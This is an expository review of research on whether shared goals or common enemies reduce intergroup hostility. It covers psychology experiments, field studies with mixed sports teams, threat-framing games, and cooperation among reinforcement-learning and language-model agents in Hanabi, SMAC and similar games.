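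Many later criticisms concern ethics and honesty. Bazar describes Perry's finding that the former campers didn't know they had been in an experiment until she contacted them more than half a century later. Several attributed some lasting discomfort to the camp. Critics also object that Sherif's summaries merged the three camps and relied mainly on the one that had worked.

Later camp studies had mixed results on how easily such hostility arises. The psychologist Lutfy Diab repeated the experiment with 18 boys from Beirut. According to *Realistic conflict theory (RCT)*, a short set of notes on this research, each team had five Christians and four Muslims, and fighting soon broke out between the teams rather than between the religions. In *A Critical Test of the Sherifs' Robbers Cave Experiments* (1983), Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer studied a troop of British scouts whose patrols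 competed at their annual camp. These boys already knew each other well, and the competition didn't turn them into enemies. Hostility that adults create among strangers in a few weeks may also be much easier to undo than long-standing hostility.

Some of the 1954 findings don't depend on a comparison group. The boys at the water tank worked together while they were still on bad terms, so they didn't need to like each other to cooperate. They threw food at each other a few hours later, so one successful joint task wasn't enough to end the hostility. Sherif and colleagues attributed the eventual change to the whole series of tasks. By the end, the boys were generous to each other when nothing required it, as with the malted milks. The camp is good evidence that such a change can happen, but not that common goals will usually cause it, or that they were the only cause here.

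### When the joint effort fails

The staff at Robbers Cave made sure that every joint task succeeded. The water came back and the truck started. So the boys may have come to like each other because they had worked together, or because they had enjoyed succeeding together.

Worchel, Virginia Andreoli and Robert Folger separated the two possibilities in a laboratory study, *The Effect of Types of Previous Interaction and Success of Combined Effort* (1973). They recruited 494 students, who came in sessions of eight to twelve and drew lots to join a Red or Blue group. The groups worked in separate rooms on two tasks, designing a treatment plan for a troubled boy and making words out of the letters of "industriously". In some sessions the groups competed for a prize of 50 cents per person. In others they could win it only by combining their results, and in the rest they worked independently.

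The experimenter then merged the two groups and gave them two more tasks, writing a toothpaste slogan and allocating trucks to drivers. Everyone would get another 50 cents for each solution that was good enough. A random schedule determined the verdicts, though they appeared to come from a teletype machine. The experimenter saw the schedule only after the group had finished the slogan. Each merged group either succeeded at both tasks or failed at both.

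Before and after the merged tasks, the students rated how much they liked each person in the room, on a scale from 1 (like very much) to 31 (dislike very much). The table shows the average rating they gave the other group.

| How the groups had dealt with each other | Before and after joint success | Before and after joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| They had competed | 16.5 → 10.3 | 16.9 → 19.4 |
| They had cooperated | 12.2 → 9.4 | 11.7 → 9.0 |
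| They had worked independently | 12.8 → 9.9 | 12.1 → 10.4 |

Former rivals who succeeded at the common goal were no more hostile afterward than anyone else. Dislike grew in only one of the six conditions, when groups competed and then failed at the common goal. When students in that condition named the three people in the room they would least like as friends, an average of 2.8 came from the other group.

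Failure didn't harm relations in this way between groups with no history of rivalry. Students who had cooperated earlier and then failed together liked each other better afterwards, and they named slightly more friends in the other group than those who had succeeded. Worchel suggests that former rivals already think of each other as lazy or incompetent, so they readily blame each other when a joint project fails, while friends console each other. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure whom the students blamed.

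This result is a problem for using shared challenges to reconcile enemies, because a challenge that matters usually carries a risk of failure, and parties with a hostile past have the most to lose from failing. Worchel advises care in choosing tasks for groups with a history of tension, and suggests that early successes might protect them from the effects of a later failure. The experiment couldn't test this, since no group experienced both success and failure. The hostility in the experiment was also mild, since it came from half an hour of competing for small sums of money.

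Five years later, a follow-up study, *Determinants of the Effect of Intergroup Cooperation on Intergroup Attraction* (Worchel, Axsom and colleagues, 1978), examined whether it matters that people can still see who belonged to which group. The researchers again had two groups compete or depend on each other, then merged them for two tasks that they either passed or failed. Some pairs of groups wore similar uniforms and others wore different ones. Joint work again increased liking for the other group, except where rivals had failed together. But the students liked the other group less after working with it if the two wore different uniforms. Worchel and colleagues inferred that joint work improves relations to the extent that it erases the old groups, and that different clothes, past rivalry and failure all hinder this.

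### Becoming one group

According to Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio's common ingroup identity model, hostility ends when people change where they draw the line between "us" and "them". The model builds on the finding that people favour their own group even when there is nothing to compete for and the groups are almost meaningless. In a well-known experiment by Henri Tajfel, boys guessed the number of dots in a picture, then gave more rewards to others who had supposedly made the same kind of mistake. If the line itself produces the favouritism, redrawing it around both groups should extend the favouritism to the former outsiders.

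Sherif thought groups are friendly or hostile depending on whether their goals are compatible or in conflict. In the new model, by contrast, common goals help mainly because they make two groups feel like one, so anything else that creates that feeling should help too. Dovidio, Gaertner and Shnabel mention reminding people that they all belong to the same school, company or nation.

In *Reducing Intergroup Bias* (1989), Gaertner, Mann and colleagues tested the idea with 360 students. Groups of three first imagined that their plane had crashed in the Minnesota woods in January, then discussed and ranked ten items from the wreck by usefulness. The experimenters then brought the groups together in pairs and treated each set of six students in one of three ways.

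Some of them became one group. They sat in alternating seats around one table, chose a new name, agreed on a single ranking and learned that they had done better than another group of six. Others remained two groups, which kept their old names, sat on opposite sides of the table and competed with each other. The rest became six individuals, who had nicknames, sat at separate tables and competed with one another. In every case the prize was a chance to win $10 in a lottery. Afterwards the students rated one another from 1 to 7 on how likeable, honest, cooperative and valuable they were.

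| How the experimenters treated the six students | Average rating of own original group | Average rating of the other original group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As one group | 5.71 | 5.54 | 0.17 |
| As two groups | 5.80 | 5.31 | 0.49 |
| As six individuals | 5.39 | 5.12 | 0.27 |

Becoming one group reduced the gap, mostly by raising the students' opinion of the former outsiders. Becoming individuals also reduced it, but mostly by lowering their opinion of their former partners, which is a less attractive route to equal treatment. Students whose two groups had stayed separate favoured their original group when choosing who would lead the six if the crash were real. Excluding those who chose themselves, 53 percent of them picked someone from their original three, compared with 37 percent of students in the single groups. With no favouritism the figure would be 40 percent, since two of the five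 others came from the same original group.

The experiment can't show that the feeling of being one group was responsible, because the students who became one group also cooperated, won, and heard that they had won before they gave their ratings. Sherif would have predicted the same result from the cooperation alone. Gaertner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that pleasure at winning should also have improved the students' opinion of their original partners, which it didn't. Among students they had treated as one group, those who felt more like one group also showed less bias, though the correlation was weak (−0.18).

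A second experiment, reported in *How Does Cooperation Reduce Intergroup Bias?* (Gaertner, Mann and colleagues, 1990), varied cooperation and the feeling of being one group separately. Without any cooperation, students led to see all six participants as one group showed less bias than those who saw two groups. When students began as two groups, cooperating made them feel more like one and reduced their bias. A statistical analysis supported the idea that cooperation reduced bias by making students feel more like one group.

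This is much stronger evidence for the model. The second result is still open to some doubt, because a student who comes to like the others for a different reason might then also describe everyone as one group. But cooperation can't explain the first result, because the students didn't cooperate. At least for small groups of students who met that day, how people divide themselves and others into groups has an effect of its own.

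It is unclear whether this would work for older and more important groups. A student loses nothing by giving up a three-person team with an invented name, but people may not want to give up a religion, a profession or a nation. They may also resent a proposal to merge, particularly if their group is the smaller one and expects to have to adopt the larger one's habits. Even the Eagles, who had existed for only a couple of weeks, complained about having to do everything with the Rattlers.

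The model can accommodate this objection, because Dovidio and colleagues include the possibility that people see themselves as two subgroups within one larger group, as members of two departments in one company might. Robbers Cave fits this version better than a complete merger. The Eagles and Rattlers split the price of the film equally between the groups, took turns going into meals, and entertained each other with alternating acts on the last night. All of these arrangements depended on there still being two groups. In the uniforms experiment, keeping a visible difference left the students liking each other less, but this isn't evidence that people must become indistinguishable before working together does any good.

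### Mixed teams in India and Iraq

Two field experiments have tested the effect of common goals on groups that were already divided. Both used sports teams, whose members need each other to win.

In *Types of Contact* (2021), Matt Lowe studied 1,261 young men from different castes in India. Some joined month-long cricket leagues, and the rest served as a control group. Lowe randomly assigned the players to single-caste or mixed-caste teams and also randomised their opponents. Players could have contact with men of other castes as teammates or as opponents, but only teammates share a goal, so the design comes close to the comparison that Sherif's camps lacked.

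Men who had more teammates from other castes made more friends across caste lines, favoured their own caste less, and traded more efficiently with men of other castes in a task that Lowe had set up. Facing more opponents from other castes generally reduced such friendships and trade. The comparison isn't perfect, because teammates also spend more time together than opponents do, but it is good evidence that a common goal changes the effect of contact, even between groups divided for far longer than the Eagles and the Rattlers. Taking part in a league also reduced the differences between castes overall, so in this case the benefits of sharing a team outweighed the harm from competing.

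Salma Mousa ran a similar experiment in northern Iraq after the war against the Islamic State, reported in *Building Social Cohesion Between Christians and Muslims Through Soccer in Post-ISIS Iraq* (2020). Mousa worked with amateur football teams of Christians whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes, and randomly assigned some teams to add Muslim players and the others to add more Christians. All the teams then played a season in the same leagues, so the difference between the two kinds of team came from who the new teammates were rather than from playing football.

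Christians with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship award, and 13 points more likely to be willing to join a mixed team the next season. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims. The vote shows that the change in behavior extended to Muslims who had never been their teammates, and the training shows that some of the change outlasted the season.

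Mousa found little effect outside football. Players from the mixed teams weren't clearly more likely to visit a restaurant in the mainly Muslim city of Mosul or attend a social event for both communities, and their stated attitudes towards Muslims in general didn't change consistently. A player could reasonably trust his Muslim teammates, and even their friends in the league, while remaining wary of a city he had recently fled. These results fall far short of the reconciliation of whole peoples that Sherif had hoped his camps would point towards. The Muslims in the league also weren't the people who had attacked the Christians, so the experiment didn't test whether people would forgive their attackers.

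Most research on reducing prejudice has tested much smaller measures than a season on a team. *Prejudice Reduction: Progress and Challenges* (2021), by Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Roni Porat and colleagues, reviewed 418 experiments reported between 2007 and 2019. About three quarters of them tested brief, inexpensive measures, such as asking people to imagine someone else's point of view, and the long-term effects of these measures are unknown. The review also found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, which would make the average effect look larger than it is. The most careful and sustained experiments often found limited effects.

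## Does a common enemy unite people, and at what cost?

There is good evidence that an opponent can increase effort within a group, but much less that it heals divisions. Sherif stopped using a common enemy to unite rival groups after his first camp, but many managers, coaches and governments assume that people who have an opponent will stop quarrelling and do their share.

### Competing teams

A fruit picker who is paid a share of the team's harvest can rest while the others work. In *Constructive Intergroup Competition as a Solution to the Free Rider Problem* (1993), Erev, Bornstein and Galili tested whether competing with a rival team would discourage this among people picking oranges in a grove. In *The Enhancing Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Performance* (1994), Bornstein and Erev review similar evidence from the laboratory and from a real-life setting. Competition between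 groups increased cooperation within them in both settings, although the laboratory players were identical and made a single choice about whether to help, while people in the real-life setting differed from one another and could vary their effort over time.

Competition between groups can also help when members hold back because they doubt one another, rather than because they are tempted to free-ride. *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination* (Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel, 1999) used the minimum-effort game, a kind of stag hunt, with groups of seven. Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7. Everyone's pay rises with the lowest effort in the group, and anyone who chose more than that loses money on the excess. All seven do best if they all choose 7, but one cautious member makes the others' extra effort a waste.

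The researchers had 210 students play ten rounds, with two groups of seven in each session. In some sessions, only the group with the higher minimum effort was paid, and if the groups tied, each got half its pay. In the other sessions, each group earned money for its own result, and some of these groups also saw the other group's result. Average effort started at about 5.6 in all the groups. By the last round, it was 5.3 in the competing groups and about 2.5 in the rest. Seeing the other group's result without competing for money made no difference.

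The payment rule probably explains part of this. Members of a losing group earned nothing, so if they expected to lose again, they risked nothing by trying a higher effort in the next round. Losing groups raised their minimum effort 51 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for winning groups. The contest also roughly halved the two groups' combined earnings at any given level of effort.

But a contest doesn't need losers. Reuben and Tyran (2008), in *Everyone is a Winner*, had 150 students play a public-goods game in groups of three or four, with ten rounds without competition and then ten in which five groups competed. Each player could contribute up to 20 units per round. The researchers ranked the groups by their total contributions and reduced the earnings of every group below first place. Groups that contributed the same amount shared a rank, so all five could come first and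 lose nothing.

| Penalty for groups below first place | Average contribution without competition | Average contribution with competition |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of earnings for each place | 6.3 | 18.4 |
| 50 percent of earnings, whatever the place | 8.8 | 17.4 |
| 5 percent of earnings for each place | 10.0 | 13.7 |

Under the harshest penalty, a player who stopped contributing while everyone else gave everything would move the group from first place to last and reduce their own earnings from 32 to 8.8, so free-riding is no longer profitable. Under the mildest penalty, full contribution isn't an equilibrium, and contributions rose least and declined again over time. Every group played without competition first, so some of the increase may come from starting the game again. Reuben and Tyran also mention earlier experiments in which competition had little or no benefit once people played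 repeatedly. They conclude that competition generally works when it makes full cooperation an equilibrium.

### A threat to the group or to oneself

Bornstein and Erev describe an experiment in which at least part of the extra cooperation came from a change in motivation, not from payoffs. An enemy could motivate people because it can harm them, or because they can harm it, and most contests involve both.

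Weisel and Zultan, in *Social Motives in Intergroup Conflict*, separated the two with 444 participants in Jena, Germany. Each belonged to a group of three, which was paired with another group. Participants started with 140 units and decided whether to contribute 50 of them. Each contribution gave every member of the contributor's group 30 units, including the contributor. In one version, contributions had no effect on the other group. In a second, each contribution also took 30 units from every member of the other group. In a third, only one group could harm the other. Contributing left the contributor 20 units worse off in all three versions, and the victims could do nothing to reduce the attackers' contributions.

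The researchers also varied how they described the game, while keeping the payoffs the same. Some participants read that their payoffs depended on their own group's total contributions or, when the other group could harm them, on how that total compared with the other group's. Others read how each contribution would affect each individual. The table shows the percentage of people who contributed.

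| | Described in terms of groups | Described in terms of individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group can harm the other | 38.3 | 41.7 |
| Both groups can harm each other | 41.7 | 22.2 |
| Only the other group can do harm | 60.4 | 26.3 |
| Only one's own group can do harm | 37.5 | 43.9 |

When participants read about groups, those whose group could be harmed but couldn't harm others contributed much more than those who faced no threat. When participants read about individuals, a threat lowered contributions. The power to harm others didn't raise contributions under either description. Weisel and Zultan conclude that people do what is good for their group when they see the group as the target, but look after themselves when they see themselves as the target.

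Participants in a mutual conflict contributed hardly more than those at peace, even though their group was also under threat. In an earlier experiment with a similar game, conflict had doubled contributions, from 27 to 55 percent. In Jena, only people who had shown concern for others in a separate task contributed more under mutual conflict. The attackers contributed no less than people at peace, which is evidence against the idea that the others held back because they were reluctant to harm outsiders.

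In a later experiment, described in *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* (Weisel and Zultan, 2021), participants in a mutual conflict contributed 48 percent of their tokens when the threat was to the group and 38 percent when it was to individuals. Half the groups could chat before deciding, and their messages give some indication of what they were thinking. Groups that talked more about helping their own side cooperated more, while talk of beating or harming the other side had no such connection with cooperation.

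Real dangers can also reduce cooperation. After mass shootings, charitable giving tends to rise across the United States but fall in the places where the shootings happened. After a cyclone, people who had contact with its victims became more generous in experiments, while those whose own property was damaged became less generous. Local companies give more to charity after small disasters and less after major ones. Weisel and Zultan think the same principle explains all these cases, though they acknowledge that the field evidence could have other explanations. For example, people who have lost a roof have less to give away. That explanation is less convincing for the shootings, because they leave most residents no poorer.

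### Rivals and bad luck

Some threats come from a rival and others from bad luck, and people may respond differently even if the payoffs are the same. Barclay and Benard (2020), in *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation*, had 120 people in Canada play business partners in groups of three for 20 rounds. In each round, a computer drew a risk, from 0 to 100 percent, that the firm would fail and its members would lose their earnings from that round and the one before. Each unit contributed lowered the risk by half a percentage point, and the experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.5 and divided them equally among the members.

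Half the groups read that rival businesses might outcompete the firm, and the other half read that it might run out of money in an uncertain economy. Less than 6 percent of the wording differed, and neither condition had an actual rival. Barclay and Benard found that people who read about rivals contributed about 7 percentage points more of their money. The difference was greatest when the risk was low, and it disappeared when the risk was high.

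This seems to conflict with the finding by Jordan and colleagues that a rival group raised contributions no more than a plain target did. Barclay and Benard suggest that a sharp, known target already gives people such a strong reason to contribute that rivalry can't add much. Their results at high risk fit this explanation, but the two experiments differ in many other ways, and an effect of 7 points among 40 groups could easily be somewhat smaller or larger in another sample. A rival probably matters most when the danger is vague or remote, because people then have the least other reason to act.

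### Cooperation that stops at the group's edge

People in these experiments helped strangers even though it left them worse off, because of little more than a group label or a change of wording. This tendency may have evolved, and there are two common explanations. One is that people's ancestors lived in small groups and usually met the same partners again, so they benefited from being generous at first. The other is that groups with many cooperators defeated groups with few. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) argues that neither explanation is enough by itself.

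Each simulated population had 40 groups of 24 members. Members met in pairs. One gave some of its endowment to the other, who received double the amount and could then give something back, which was also doubled. If both gave their whole endowment, each ended up with twice what it started with. A member's strategy set its opening gift and its response to each possible gift from its partner. Strategies that earned more became more common, and mutations introduced new ones.

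Under repeated interaction alone, cooperation often arose but never lasted. Escalating strategies established it by giving back more than they received until both partners gave everything. Once everybody gives everything from the start, strict and lenient escalators behave identically, so the population can drift towards leniency. It is then vulnerable to "ambiguous reciprocity", Efferson and colleagues' term for giving back more than one receives when the partner gives little, but less when the partner gives a lot.

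An example shows why leniency matters. Suppose an ambiguous player gives 30 percent of the endowment when its partner gave nothing, 70 percent when its partner gave everything, and amounts in between for partial gifts. A strict escalator gives 20 percent when its partner gave nothing, a lenient one gives 80 percent, and both give 100 percent when their partner gave everything. Over many rounds with a strict escalator, the ambiguous player earns about 1.7 times the endowment per round, less than the 2 that two full cooperators earn. With a lenient escalator, it earns about 2.2, more than the cooperators. Ambiguous players then spread, until players who always give back less than they receive displace them and cooperation collapses.

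Competition between groups also failed by itself under most conditions. People who move between groups make the groups more alike, and they may take away the gains from cooperation before the groups compete. Competition worked alone only when migration was low, the gains stayed in the group, and the richer group was very likely to win.

When the simulated groups had both repeated interaction and competition, cooperation survived under a much wider range of conditions, and often at a far higher level than the sum of the two separate effects. Repeated interaction made full cooperation possible, and competition protected it because groups that became less cooperative produced less and tended to lose. The strategies that evolved were generous and escalating towards members of the same group, but they started low with outsiders and gave back less than they received.

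Efferson and colleagues found the same pattern in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. Members of two farming groups, the Ngenika and the Perepka, played the game once, anonymously, knowing only their partner's group. Each had 5 kina, about half a good day's wage for a labourer. First movers gave considerably more to partners from their own group. Second movers tended to give back more than they received when their partner was from their own group, and less when their partner was from the other. The groups live about 30 kilometres apart, and nobody remembered any hostility between them.

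The match between model and experiment is striking, but it can't establish how the behavior evolved. Upbringing or local custom could produce the same pattern, and the experiment compared only one pair of groups. It also involved no common enemy, so it doesn't show that a threat makes people more cooperative today. If the model is right, though, conflict helped to create a kind of cooperation that excludes outsiders, and anyone who uses an enemy to encourage it should expect people to cooperate only within their group.

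### After wars

In *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), Bauer, Blattman and colleagues reviewed nearly 20 studies with evidence from more than 40 countries. People who had experienced wartime violence tended afterwards to take a larger part in community life and to cooperate more with others. Some evidence suggested that they cooperated especially with their own group, in which case the increased cooperation would not necessarily make another war less likely.

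These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that a threat to oneself makes people selfish, since many of the people in the studies had suffered personally. Timing may explain some of the difference, because the review covers behaviour after the wars, while the laboratory experiments measured immediate responses. It also matters what people are cooperating on, because someone can lose faith in a leader or a war and still help the neighbours. According to Weisel and Zultan, the attacks of 11 September 2001 increased public support for President Bush, but people with personal ties to the dead were less likely to approve of him.

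### Foreign threats and party politics

Some American commentators hope that a dangerous foreign rival would bring Republicans and Democrats together, as they believe the Soviet Union once did. The parties grew more divided after the Cold War, but it is hard to tell whether losing a rival was the cause, because in the same period southern states moved towards the Republicans and Congress changed its rules in ways that rewarded party discipline. Experiments can change the threat while leaving everything else the same.

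In *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States*, Yeung and Xu showed Americans real messages about the threat from China and varied which party's leaders the messages came from. They could do this because the Trump and Biden administrations had described the threat in similar terms. Supporters of both parties became more favourable to an assertive foreign policy, but by about the same amount, so the gap between them remained. Their dislike of each other didn't measurably change, whichever party's leaders the messages came from.

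Schwartz and Tierney (2025), in *Us and Them*, also found in a series of survey experiments that vivid foreign threats alone don't reduce polarization. They argue that a threat does so only if it is vivid and leaders of both parties agree about it. This is plausible, but it makes a common enemy less useful as a remedy, because agreement between the parties is part of what the enemy was supposed to bring about. Reading a message on a screen is a much weaker experience than living through an attack, so neither study rules out a larger effect in a real crisis.

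Some evidence suggests that a common enemy can make other divisions less noticeable. In experiments that the psychologist Felicitas Flade describes for SPSP, participants saw people making statements and later had to recall who said what. When the speakers had discussed a common threat such as terrorism or disease, participants were less likely to confuse speakers of the same race or gender with one another, which suggests that they were paying less attention to those categories. The same happened when Israeli participants saw Jewish and Arab speakers discussing the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians. The speakers didn't have to cooperate or even like each other. But the experiments measured only memory, so they don't show that paying less attention to a person's group makes people more willing to help that person.

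The unity a common enemy creates may also consist largely of hostility to outsiders. PoliSciData's *External Threat Increases National Identity, But Mostly by Fueling Outgroup Hostility* summarises a 2025 experiment in the United States by Nicholas Sambanis and Amber Hye-Yon Lee. A foreign threat made people identify more with the nation, but this showed mainly as hostility to foreigners and much less as affection for the country. People stayed as attached to their party as before, provided they saw no conflict between party and nation.

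### Who gains from a bigger threat?

If danger makes people contribute more, anyone who benefits from their contributions has a reason to exaggerate the danger. Weisel and Zultan cite research showing that democratic leaders are more likely to start conflicts with other states during unrest at home or when their position is weak. This doesn't prove that leaders start conflicts to gain support, since the same crisis might cause both the unrest and the conflict.

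The business partners in Barclay and Benard's experiment never saw the true risk of failure, only an announced figure. Before the announcement, each group member could secretly pay to raise or lower that figure by 5 percentage points per unit spent, so Barclay and Benard could observe exaggeration directly. One member of each group had a higher rank, which brought 80 units per round instead of 50, and could lose that rank to the others by keeping too little money.

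High-ranking members spent an average of 1.50 units per round on raising the figure. This increased it by 7.5 points and led the other two members to contribute about 1.80 units more between them. The high-ranking member got back only 0.90 of those 1.80 units through the shared fund. Barclay and Benard still consider the exaggeration cost-effective, and it can be if you include the increase in safety. The extra contributions made the firm slightly less likely to fail and left the other members with less money to compete for the top rank.

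High-ranking members exaggerated more than the others only when the threat was a rival business, and the difference was small. Earlier experiments by the same researchers had found this difference more generally. Low-ranking members also exaggerated, and on balance they raised the announced risk in 19 of the 20 rounds. All participants knew their partners could tamper with the announcement, but they still contributed more when the announced risk was higher.

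## Does a shared reward remove rivalry among reinforcement-learning agents?

If every agent receives exactly the same reward, no agent can gain at another's expense. The agents may still fail to cooperate because they can misunderstand each other. If they share only part of their rewards, some conflict of interest remains, and how much sharing is enough depends on the game.

### One reward for everyone

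Researchers call a problem fully cooperative when all the agents receive the same reward, R, at each step. Training looks for the policies that give the highest expected total

J = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The whole team has a single J. An agent that sacrifices itself for the others loses nothing by doing so, provided the team's total goes up.

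The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, is a fully cooperative test with a common enemy. Each agent controls one unit in a small battle from the video game StarCraft II and sees only what is near that unit. The opposing squad follows a script, and the battle ends when one side is wiped out or time runs out. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard settings, under which the squad's rewards include 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. Researchers usually report the percentage of battles won. A later version, SMACv2, randomises the units and their starting positions. According to *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this discourages agents from memorising a fixed battle.

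In the card game Hanabi, players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, so they rely on hints from the others about colours and numbers. Each correctly played card earns a point, up to a maximum of 25. Three mistakes end the game. The team then scores 0 under the rules in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), though some researchers let it keep its points.

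In Overcooked, two cooks in a kitchen carry onions to a pot and deliver the soup for a joint score. They have to work out who does what and who gives way when they meet in a narrow passage.

Agents now do very well at parts of these tests. In Hanabi, the best agents average about 24.5 out of 25 points when they play with their training partners. This is close to the highest possible average, because some shuffles of the deck make a perfect score impossible. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports win rates of at least 85 percent on several easy SMAC maps. On a larger map, the method won 7 percent of battles after only 50,000 training steps, while none of the six methods it was compared with won more than 3 percent.

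Agents with a common enemy can still fail to learn how to fight it. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) found that when rewards were sparse, a standard training method won no battles on three SMAC maps, including one with just three marines on each side. Agents can also collect more reward without winning more often. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two methods in SMACv2 that won about equally often, although one collected slightly more reward.

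None of these games contains a rivalry that the common task could end. The marines in SMAC have never competed with each other, and no marine has a separate interest that the enemy could use to turn it against the others. A high win rate is evidence that agents can coordinate against an enemy, but not that an enemy can reconcile agents that were working against each other. To test that, an experiment would have to follow the order of events at Robbers Cave by first training two groups of agents on competing rewards until they harm each other, and then introducing a problem that they can solve only together.

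### Strangers with the same goal

Even without rivalry, agents often fail when they meet partners from a separate training run. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate the reason in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, both receive its reward, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. Agents from separate runs have usually settled on different levers, so they match only one time in nine and average about 0.11. They would do much better with the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, but agents that train together abandon it because the others give a higher reward.

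In Hanabi, the equivalent of a lever is a private code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of an agent that hints "blue" to tell its partner to play the first card from the left, which works only if both agents know the code. Hu and colleagues found one agent that hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and another that took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Agents trained with a leading method averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. Both agents receive the same points, so neither gains from the low score, even though it looks like sabotage.

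Their remedy, other-play, trains each agent with a partner that sees the game under different labels. Instead of maximising J(π₁, π₂), the score of two policies playing together, training maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, this means shuffling the colours separately for each player. A code that depends on blue then stops working, because the partner may see the blue cards as red. Other-play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding a training task in which agents predicted whether each of their cards was playable raised it to 22.07. Some private codes survive the shuffling. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

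Other-play also requires the designer to know in advance which relabellings leave the game unchanged. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found a simpler remedy that doesn't require this knowledge. Standard training methods already include a small bonus for somewhat random choices, which keeps agents exploring. The researchers made this bonus at least five times larger, and after training they had the agents always take the action they rated highest. The table shows average Hanabi scores.

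| Number of players | Small bonus: training partners | Small bonus: strangers | Large bonus: training partners | Large bonus: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With the small bonus, four agents that averaged 24.59 with their training partners scored almost nothing with strangers. The large bonus nearly closed this gap with very little loss in performance. A plausible explanation is that a private code can't develop while both players act fairly randomly, but a hint that gives real information about the cards is still useful. The remedy failed in Yokai, a newer cooperative card game, where the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

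The "strangers" in these experiments are also rather alike, since they come from the same program run from different random starting points. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this inflates the scores. They trained other-play agents for Yokai with 22 variants of the program and discarded the 11 variants whose agents scored too low even with their training partners. Agents from the other 11 scored 4.89 on average with strangers from the same variant and 4.85 with strangers from a different one. So small differences in programming don't seem to matter much, at least for this method in this game. All the developers would still have to agree to use other-play.

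Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners, so that it can't rely on the habits of one. But it is hard to produce partners that differ in useful ways. Hu and colleagues tried training with a population of agents in Hanabi and didn't get high cross-play scores. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead let an adversary distort the partner's behaviour as harmfully as possible during training, while penalising the adversary for straying far from how the partner really plays. They also tried this on pairs of language models that debated school maths problems, counting an answer as correct only if both models ended up with it. The method beat ordinary training in all six pairings of models that hadn't trained together, by 3 to 19 percent.

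Language models might have an advantage here because they have all learned from similar text and could fall back on ordinary meanings. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) found preliminary evidence of this in Hanabi teams that mixed two older models. In teams of their own kind, the models averaged 11.3 and 14.9 points, and the mixed teams scored between those averages. The mixed teams' scores did not collapse as they did in reinforcement learning, though all of these scores are far below 24.

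Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that ordinary meanings can also mislead. In one of their games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Both gain 10 if Bob is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal by turning a light on or off, which doesn't affect the reward, or remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal, which reduces the joint reward by 5. Without an agreed meaning for the light, acting on it earns 0 on average, so removing the wall is better because it guarantees a gain of 5.

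Most pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on for a cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. In its written reasoning, each model treated its own interpretation as the usual one. Agents that wrote programs for the game often relied on alphabetical order, which puts the cat first in English but the dog first in German (*Hund* before *Katze*). When told that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5 percent of games, down from about 75 percent, although its copies didn't reliably agree on what the light meant. Newer models weren't consistently better, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

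Agents given a short set of shared principles that told them to avoid arbitrary conventions consistently removed the wall. But in games that gave them time to develop a convention, the same principles kept them settling for the safe option. Like other-play, shared principles also require agreement between developers.

### Games with something to fight over

A small individual penalty can bring conflict back into a cooperative task. In Qu and colleagues' kitchen game, based on Overcooked, both agents gain 1 when either picks up an onion and 10 when either puts one in the pot, but each agent loses 0.2 whenever it moves and 2 for a collision. Under standard training, one agent always learned to stay put while the other did the work. Such a pair can score well, but two idle agents from different runs get nothing done when paired. With the adversarial training, both agents worked, and their scores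 held up when they were paired with agents they had not trained with.

Melting Pot, the collection of test scenarios that includes the shared room of apples, has many games in which each agent collects its own reward. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, studied three of them:

- In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples for 1 point each. Apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers.
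- In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean. Cleaning the river earns nothing.
- In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose what to eat. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 points split among everyone, and a blue one gives 3 points split among everyone else.

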